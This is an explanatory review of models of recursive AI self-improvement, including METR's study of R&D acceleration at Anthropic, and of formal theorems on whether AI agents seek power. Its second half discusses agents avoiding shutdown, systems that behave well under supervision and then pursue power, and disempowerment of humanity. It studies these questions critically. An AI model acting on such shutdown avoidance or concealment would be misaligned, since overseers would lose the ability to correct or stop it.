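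The most general of these models is in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a working paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek for the National Bureau of Economic Research. It treats research fields as a network in which advances in one field can speed up others, and adds the loop through economic output. For example, suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises the pace of software research by 0.7% and of hardware research by 0.4%, and that a 1% improvement in hardware does the reverse:

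$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, since 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, the pace of research in each rises by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. In general, growth accelerates when the dominant eigenvalue of this matrix, here 1.1, exceeds 1. An analyst who studies one field at a time can therefore miss an acceleration that the fields would produce together.

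### A feedback graph with a threshold of 1

Cunningham and colleagues build on this network theory but start from a much smaller model, which they draw as a graph. Each node is a quantity, and an arrow runs from one quantity to another that it helps produce. The arrow's strength is an elasticity. In the baseline graph, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $C$ is the capability of AI systems and $\dot{A}$ is the pace at which researchers improve the algorithms. Efficiency doubles when a given level of capability takes half as much training compute. On one such measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

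A feedback loop is a path through the graph that leads back to its starting point. One loop runs directly from efficiency to the pace of improvement, because past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder. The other, which Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop, runs through capability. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms.

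To get the strength of a loop, multiply the elasticities along it. If 1% more efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raises the pace of improvement by 1.2%, the core loop has a strength of $0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.6$. The strengths of separate loops add up. With a direct loop of 0.3, the total is

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} = 0.3 + 1.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9.$$

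The total corresponds to the exponent in the power law, so the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is again 1. With a total of 0.9, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 7%. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the 1.2 rises to 1.6, the total becomes 1.1, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 7%. Cunningham and colleagues let the total change over time, whereas the exponent is constant.

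They give several reasons why it might pass 1 and then drop back. AI may help with only some of the algorithms that go into a model, so that the others become a bottleneck. Some algorithms also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which the condition holds only for a while.

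An acceleration could also stay narrow. The core loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, a well-defined kind of problem with results that a computer can check, but it can run without AI that is good at other work, such as running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term in narrow abilities than in the broad abilities that matter to the economy, although narrow gains might spill over.

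In larger loops, more capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for chips and data that make the next models more capable. These loops can push the total above 1 even when the core loop alone is below 1, and they already operate within individual companies. Cunningham and colleagues leave them out of their calibration, partly because they are slower.

### The September 2026 calibration

Nobody can yet measure every arrow in the graph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into one quantity, research effort $R$. The condition then becomes a product of three terms:

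$$\text{return to research} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

Following Eth and Davidson, the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort when progress is steady. Efficiency in the main stage of training has roughly tripled each year, according to a 2024 estimate. The number of staff and chips at AI companies has also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about $\ln 3 / \ln 3 = 1$.

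To measure capability, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks. The index rises by about 7.1 points when training compute triples, or about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, which makes $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ about 6.5.

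The remaining term, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more index point. Since $1 \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times 6.5$ must exceed 1, the gain has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15%. For example, if research effort triples, efficiency also triples, which adds 7.1 points to the index. The loop sustains itself only if those 7.1 points triple research effort again, which requires a gain of about 15% per point.

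To see how large the gain has been, Cunningham and colleagues compared two models from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey that Anthropic published with another 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

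$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087,$$

or about 9% a point. Multiplying by 6.5 gives the loop a strength of 0.56, a little over half of what it needs.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and engineers' labour is only part of what research requires. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% per point. By contrast, Kwa (2026) argued that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, based on Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. His argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

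But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to increase, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The threshold is a present loop strength of 1, so the relevant gain is the one from the latest point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, which raises the required gain to about 18%. Another estimate, which also covers later stages of training, is tenfold a year. With the same threefold growth in effort, this makes the return to research about 2.1 and lowers the required gain to about 7%, so the rough 9% would be above the threshold. The finding that the condition does not hold therefore depends on which measure of past algorithmic progress is right.

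### Whether compute would be a bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to run experiments, so adding researchers helps little if they have to wait for chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other work. Whether more AI labour could make up for a fixed supply of chips depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how much a company changes its mix of the two when their relative price changes. If a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages leads a company to use 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2.

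The effect on research can be very large. The table shows how output changes in a standard production function, with equal weight on researchers and compute, when the number of researchers rises a hundredfold and compute stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | about 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2.58 | about 35 times |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and fitted two versions of the production function. One gave an elasticity of about 2.58, which would mean researchers could largely replace compute, and the other gave about zero, which would mean they couldn't replace it at all.

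The versions disagree because they measure compute differently. The higher estimate uses raw computing power. As its price fell relative to wages, the companies bought far more of it per researcher, as they would if compute could substitute for researchers. The lower estimate uses the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive as models grew, but the number per researcher changed little, so the companies seem to have needed compute and researchers in fixed proportions.

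If a company's compute per researcher and its largest model both grow a hundredfold, each researcher has a hundred times as much computing power but can run no more full-scale experiments than before. Whether computing power or the number of full-scale experiments is the right measure of research resources depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. If small experiments are enough, automated researchers could make much faster progress on a fixed stock of chips, but if the important effects appear only at full scale, they would soon have to wait for computing power.

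The data cover only four companies over eleven years, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest experiments in which companies randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Training runs may need more compute too. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been faster for large models, at 2.5 times a year, than for small ones, at 1.5 times a year. In an extreme case, new algorithms would help only as long as training compute kept growing, and an intelligence explosion on fixed compute would stall. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that large models progressed faster because companies with rapidly growing compute had good reason to look for algorithms that work at large scale. If compute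 stopped growing, AI researchers would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs.

Spending more compute on automated researchers may also bring rapidly diminishing returns. METR tested this in July 2026 with an AI agent that tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human enthusiasts compete. People's labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agent found its first gains cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agent's result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about other tasks or later models.

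### Separate conditions for capability and efficiency

Many of these models count one very good AI researcher as equivalent to some number of mediocre ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper instead applies the task model of Aghion, Jones and Jones to AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power delivers on those tasks. Both improve as AI technology advances, while the number of people and chips stays fixed.

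In this model, neither kind of improvement can replace the other. If AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can raise research output by no more than a factor of

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}.$$

Tadepalli uses a $\sigma$ of 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, adding more of it can raise output to at most about 5.9 times what people would produce alone. Part of that gain comes from people all moving to the other half of the tasks. Output is already 4.3 times as high with ten AI researcher-equivalents for every human, and 5.8 times as high with a thousand. The limit rises further only if AI can do more of the tasks.

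Greater capability alone doesn't help for long either. If a company has AI labour equivalent to ten researchers for every human it employs, its total labour is equivalent to eleven researchers per human, even if AI can do every task, because automating more tasks only spreads the same AI labour over more work.

By a software intelligence explosion, Tadepalli means self-sustaining acceleration in AI technology. He proves that it requires both

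$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1.$$

Here $\lambda$ and $\beta$ mean the same as in Jones's equation. When technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by $\eta$% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by $\mu$%. The left condition is for efficiency and the right one is for capability. The smaller return determines how fast growth ultimately speeds up or slows down. AI never does every research task in this model, so an explosion can happen without full automation, but the remaining human share must shrink fast enough.

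Tadepalli estimated capability using METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. He combined its growth with data on how long tasks take people, and assumed that the share of tasks above a given length falls by a constant percentage each time that length doubles. Each doubling of the horizon then reduces the share of tasks that AI can't do by the same percentage. He estimated the return at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

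Both central estimates are above 1, but the one for efficiency is only barely above it. Tadepalli drew random values for the uncertain inputs many times and found an explosion in 49% of the draws. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of all draws. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ tenfold, and learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

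The 49% is a result for this model, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out shortages of compute for experiments or training. If Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate is right, progress could stall even if the conditions hold. Tadepalli's finding about efficiency is more robust than the percentage, and it agrees with the September calibration, where the choice between threefold and tenfold efficiency growth changed the answer.

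### METR's study of Anthropic

Until November 2026, outsiders had to estimate most of these quantities from public models and company statements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, used internal data. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and saw data on training, compute and the results of unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also interviewed about 15 employees, though METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

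The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes an estimate that scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though Infobae notes that METR considered this very uncertain. If it is right, scores would have risen at about 1.2 times their earlier rate without the extra help from AI.

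Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. It was about 1.7 before METR added Anthropic's newest unreleased models. After weighing other evidence, METR gave an overall range of 1.3 to 3. It also cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, so the result may not extend to the "messy" work that Chan and Huamani describe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to be narrow at first, as it would be if it were limited to easily graded tasks.

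Readers can check only part of the argument, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

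Anthropic's public account had been more cautious, stating in August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, which is a different test from whether the feedback loop is stronger than 1.

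A doubled rate of progress doesn't show that the loop is that strong. Take the strength of 0.56 from the September calibration, and suppose that human work and new chips add 10 points to the index. The better AI then adds 5.6 points, which lead to another 3.1, and so on. The additions shrink each time and come to about 23 points in all. In general, a loop of constant strength $s$, where $s$ is below 1, eventually multiplies the pace of progress by

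$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

A strength of 0.56 would make progress about 2.3 times as fast as without the loop. Progress would keep that pace only while the supply of people and chips kept growing, and would otherwise slow down. By the same formula, a 1.9-fold speed-up needs a strength of only about 0.47, and the ends of METR's interval correspond to 0.33 and 0.64.

These strengths are not estimates of Anthropic's loop, because the formula assumes that AI contributed nothing before October 2025, that it caused the whole speed-up, and that the pace has had time to settle. Progress at 1.9 times its old rate is also consistent with a loop stronger than 1, which would pass through that rate as progress accelerated. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to know whether the pace keeps rising after they subtract the effect of growing staff and compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training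 compute as the cause, but compute could still have been growing as quickly as before. Self-sustaining acceleration requires progress to keep speeding up without any growth in compute.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded from a "naive extrapolation" that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. This has some support from METR, which saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR lacked confidence in its finding and had changed its understanding of the bottlenecks several times. For the extrapolation to hold, AI must also become much better at working alone. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant, though there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

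METR's study is most useful to the September calibration as a check on the whole loop. Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on engineers' impressions of their own productivity, whereas METR measured the rise in model scores directly. A loop of about half the required strength would produce the rise METR found. The two sources are not fully independent, since Cunningham works at METR and METR helped fund the paper. The study also weakens the paper's assumption that the return to research equals a simple ratio of growth rates. That holds only when progress is steady, and progress at Anthropic is no longer steady.

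The staff's latest reports suggest the loop may have strengthened since. The Indian Express reports that in October, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At the threshold of 15% per index point, productivity doubles in about 4.5 points, so the reported gain between the two models exceeds the threshold if the newer one scores less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5. But METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, because employees gave them in informal polls with little effort, and a faster engineer does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

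Cunningham and colleagues had asked AI companies to publish better figures, including how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending is split between staff and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Anthropic plans to publish an analysis of how fast AI is progressing at the company. If it includes those figures, they will help calibrate the models more than another estimate of the overall speed-up would.

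## Theorems on whether artificial agents seek power

The danger from rapid self-improvement depends partly on whether the improved systems would try to take control from people. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that power helps with almost any goal, and computer scientists and philosophers have since looked for proofs. It is easy to overstate what they found, because discussions of the subject often run together four different claims:

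1. Power is useful for many different goals.
2. Agents that pursue their goals optimally usually take power when they can.
3. AI systems trained by realistic methods will take power.
4. Those systems will permanently disempower humanity.

An agent may not pursue something even if it would help the agent achieve its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him with many of his goals. Yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. He notes that a single sentence in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves from what is useful to what agents will pursue.

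Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) proved a theorem about resource extraction by optimal agents. Their model divides the world into regions, and at each step the agent moves resources between them. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and what new resources it yields. Suppose the agent cares about a factory but not about a forest. Its best strategy is to fell the trees if doing so uses up less than the timber is worth to the factory. Tarsney (2025) objects in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that theorems with such specific rules can give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of goals and situations.

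### Power as average success

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, worked with Markov decision processes in general, and most later theorems build on their model. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published the paper in 2021. By power they mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it in a state $s$, draw a reward for every state at random, work out how well an optimal policy would do from $s$ onwards, and average the answer over many draws:

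$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from $s$ under the reward function $R$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't influence. The fraction in front converts the total into something like a reward per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

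Suppose a robot stands at a fork. Going left leads to a single end state, A. Going right leads to a junction, from which the robot can move to B, C or D. The robot stays in whichever of these four states it reaches and collects that state's reward at every step. If the four rewards are independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, the power of A is the average of one such number, 1/2. The power of the junction is the average of the largest of three, 3/4.

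Power defined this way is almost automatically useful for many goals, but that doesn't settle whether an optimal agent seeks it. If the robot is patient, so that only its long-run reward per step counts, it should go right whenever the highest of the four rewards is at B, C or D. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal three times in four. With 99 end states on the right, it would be optimal 99 times in 100. If only the next reward counted, the robot would compare A with the junction and go each way half the time.

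Turner and colleagues used a symmetry argument to get a result that held for more than one way of drawing rewards. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns any reward function that makes left the best choice, such as 10 for A, 5 for B, 2 for C and 0 for D, into one that makes right the best choice. Different functions stay different after the swap. So among all the arrangements of a given set of rewards, which Turner and colleagues call its orbit, left is the best choice in at most half. The numbers 10, 5, 2 and 0 have 24 arrangements. Left is the best choice in the six that put the 10 at A, and right is the best choice in the other eighteen.

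The same proof works whenever one action's options contain a copy of another's, meaning that relabelling some states turns every path available after the second action into a path available after the first. "Most" in these theorems means at least half of the arrangements in each orbit, leaving out ties. Modellers usually represent shutdown as an end state that leads nowhere else, so patient optimal agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, a player that runs into a ghost reaches one "game over" state, while a player that survives can reach thousands of other end states.

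However, a state with more power is not always the better choice. Turner and colleagues give a small example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, yet the second is optimal twice as often, because the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions. It is also unclear what "useful for a goal" should mean. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and argues that neither supports a dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

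Turner and colleagues proved a version of the claim for optimal agents in fully observable environments with finitely many states. They conjectured, but did not prove, that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they wrote that nobody yet formally understood when power-seeking disempowers others.

### How the result depends on the rewards

The figure of three in four holds if the rewards for all four end states are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under other assumptions, it can fall to zero.

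| Rewards at the end states | How often going right is optimal |
|---|---|
| All four independent, between 0 and 1 | 3/4 |
| B, C and D always share one reward; A has its own; both between 0 and 1 | 1/2 |
| A between 0 and 2; B, C and D between 0 and 1; all independent | 3/8 |
| A always 1; B, C and D always below 1 | 0 |

If B, C and D are much the same, having all three is no better than having one. If developers reliably give the off state the highest reward, an optimal robot always switches itself off.

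The theorem is still true in all of these cases, because it compares each distribution with its rearrangements. When A has the range from 0 to 2, going right is optimal only 3/8 of the time. When B, C or D has the wider range instead, going right is optimal 7/8 of the time. Three of the four arrangements therefore favour going right, as the theorem requires. But a developer who deliberately gave A the wider range did not pick one of the four at random.

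Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be likelier in practice than others, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may well be right, but counting arrangements can't show it, because the difficulty depends on how developers choose rewards and how well they can test the results.

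### From optimal agents to trained ones

Trained AI systems rarely act optimally, so Turner and colleagues also define power relative to the policies an agent can actually find. We wouldn't say that someone buying a lottery ticket has the power to win, for example, just because she could in principle pick the winning one. In their example there are five end states, two of which can each be reached only by choosing one exact action out of an astronomical number. If rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. One that has learned how to reach the three easy states has a power of 3/4, and one that can reach all five has a power of 5/6. Agents can thus gain power by learning as well as by moving to a better position.

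*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removes the theorem's assumption of optimality. The new result covers any decision-making procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a setting leads to the first set, rearranging it leads to the second. If $n$ different rearrangements always work and always give distinct settings, then at least $n$ times as many settings in each orbit lead to the second set as to the first. At the fork, the robot's designer can swap A's reward with that of B, C or D, so $n$ is 3. This recovers the ratio of three to one, whereas the original theorem guaranteed only that at least as many reward functions favor going right as going left.

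The condition is very broad. One of their examples that meets it is a procedure for Pac-Man that has no goal. It runs into the ghost if a number is set to 1 and survives if the number is set to anything from 2 to 6, so five of the six settings keep the player alive. A procedure that ignores its setting and picks an outcome at random also qualifies, while one that always runs into the ghost does not. Proving that a system "tends to seek power" in this sense is a much weaker result than proving that it plans to get power.

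To connect the theorem with machine learning, Turner and Tadepalli analysed *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects items from many rooms. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, whatever the rewards are. An algorithm that explores a few more rooms can find a sword. It may stay in the first room with a key if keys are worth more than swords, but it leaves to get the sword if the two rewards are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better algorithms are more retargetable, and that AI agents are not yet dangerous in this way because they can't carry out complicated enough plans. They expect sufficiently advanced training to produce power-seeking in the real world under most reward settings.

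This last step depends on what training does to a network, which they did not measure. They call it speculation that different rewards would give a capable system different internal goals. Their results also don't apply to systems that nobody can retarget. They accept that power-seeking need not be worrying in a system whose aims match people's interests.

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner went well beyond the theorems and predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. But in an essay the same year, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he warned against treating a reward function as a description of a trained system's goals. Rewards determine how an algorithm adjusts the network during training, which affects its later behavior, but they don't guarantee that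 the network will try to get reward, especially in situations unlike those in training. Turner and Tadepalli repeat the warning in a footnote. If this warning is correct, counts of reward functions can't be treated as counts of the goals that trained systems end up with.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to fill this gap. They define the training-compatible goal set as every goal consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of them. They then prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid doing so.

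In the fork example, much can depend on the training. If training never covers any of the four end states, it leaves their values open, and a goal chosen at random from the compatible set favours going right three times in four, as before. If training has fixed the value of the off state at 0.9, and the other three values are still random numbers between 0 and 1, at least one of them exceeds 0.9 only about 27% of the time. Krakovna and Kramar get closer to trained systems than the earlier theorems do, but their conclusion holds only if such systems have goals of this kind and the simplifying assumptions are roughly right about which goals training favours.

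*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training might favour goals that lead to power-seeking. A system with such a goal would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, so it would receive high rewards and training would reinforce the goal. Once it noticed that training had ended, it could seek power more openly. The argument assumes that the system already has such a goal and understands when people are supervising it.

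Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, answers the common objection that people want power because of their evolutionary history, which machines don't share. He replies that power helps with most objectives, so the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on machines resembling people. He takes more seriously another version of the objection, that no one was trying to prevent power-seeking when humans evolved, and developers who do try to prevent it in AI may not find it very hard.

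### What randomly chosen desires imply

Another approach is to treat a machine's desires as unknown and ask what rationality alone would make it do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly drawn desires and finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later.

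A simple example explains the bias against chance. Suppose that Sia can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D. If her utilities for the four outcomes are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, each certain outcome is the best option about 35% of the time, and the coin toss is best about 29% of the time. The coin toss is best less often because its value is the average of two utilities, and an average is less likely to be very high than a single number.

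The bias towards keeping desires supports one item on Bostrom's list, goal preservation. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, however, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

The other two biases can conflict. An action that opens up more choices belongs to more of Sia's possible plans, but it also makes the outcome less predictable. Answering readers of an early draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. He called his assumptions about rationality standard and suggested that critics should instead question how he assigns probabilities to Sia's possible desires. He assumes that knowing how much Sia likes one possible world gives no information about how much she likes any other. Real goals usually give similar worlds similar values, as in the example where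 B, C and D shared a reward and the extra options gave the robot no advantage.

Tarsney wrote partly in reply to Gallow and to earlier work by Thorstad. He reads Gallow as accepting some convergent instrumental goals but not power-seeking, and tries to work out what is right in the claim that power is such a goal. He uses a decision tree, which branches at the agent's choices and at chance events until it reaches a final outcome, instead of a model with rewards at every step. A lottery gives each outcome a probability, and an agent has more power where it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. His "random agent" maximises expected utility, with utilities drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no range of utilities, and gives zero probability to indifference between all outcomes.

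The results depend on what "wider" means. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose it, though not certain to. If the position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and would accept at least a small risk to reach it. Extra money or computing power might come close to this if it improves the chances of success at any aim. Survival also roughly fits the pattern, since an agent that survives could do nothing and get the same lottery as if someone had destroyed it.

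Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely fit either description, because most actions close off something that another action would leave open. He therefore also compares ranges after relabelling the outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the wider range as the narrower one, but sometimes no more likely. Suppose that one action gives outcomes X, Y and Z probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while the alternative leads to a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The alternative offers more lotteries, but the decision depends only on whether the agent prefers X to Y, and a random agent is equally likely to prefer either.

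He also proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that assigns a utility of 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 11/12 from the second. An agent that assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. We therefore can't say which option gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, without knowing something about the agent's goals.

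Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that the claim might be of little use for prediction. His propositions support the claim that power is useful for many goals and part of the claim about optimal agents, but they don't cover trained systems. He doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and he is sceptical of arguments that heavily optimised systems must maximise expected utility.

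### From seeking power to disempowering humanity

Thorstad argues that catastrophe requires a much stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power, or something else, so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he had already separated this kind of question from whether power is useful. In the 2026 paper, he argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

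The usual informal argument is that developers will fail to give AI systems the right goals. Thorstad replies that failure comes in degrees, and that a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Well-known failures include an agent that put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing dry tomatoes, and one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. He thinks these failures depend heavily on the systems being very simple, and that language models understand what people mean much better. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

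GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that a language model can recognise a terrible plan, but weak evidence about what a more capable system would do when working towards a goal on its own for a long time. Turner had already answered a similar objection in his thesis, arguing that an AI system might know exactly what people wanted and still not do it because it was optimising for something else.

One of Thorstad's three objections to the work of Turner and colleagues is that the theorems address a different question from whether agents would disempower people. An agent that avoids shutdown so that it can keep helping people or saving whales is still seeking power in the formal sense. He adds, following Gallow, that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney agrees that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If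 friends ordering a pizza would each go along with whatever anyone else suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. But he thinks that when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, power is at least partly competitive.

Another objection is that developers could easily remove the threat. Suppose they replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 30 states and the robot at the fork draws their rewards in the same way as those of the other states, the best of the 33 end states is in Dreamland about 91% of the time. Either most agents would go there, which solves the problem, or they would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike. Thorstad finds the second possibility plausible, but it means that we can predict little about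 what agents will do from the number of states.

Turner and Tadepalli's work suggests a reply to the Dreamland example. In their theorem, the relevant outcomes are those that a change of setting can make a system bring about. Developers want to direct AI systems towards useful tasks rather than different ways of counting sheep, and many useful tasks require a system to keep running. This reply is reasonable, but it replaces a count of states with a judgement about which goals developers will train into their systems.

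Thorstad's remaining objection is that counting rearranged goals doesn't show which goals an agent is likely to have. Suppose he gives a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street, −100 to robbing her, −150 to blackmailing her and −500 to murdering her. Of the 24 ways to rearrange these values, 18 make a crime the best choice. It doesn't follow that he could easily have become a criminal, because his upbringing did not assign the values at random. He expects a reasonably trained superintelligent system to learn that disempowering humanity is worse than shutting down, however many worse outcomes the system could bring about.

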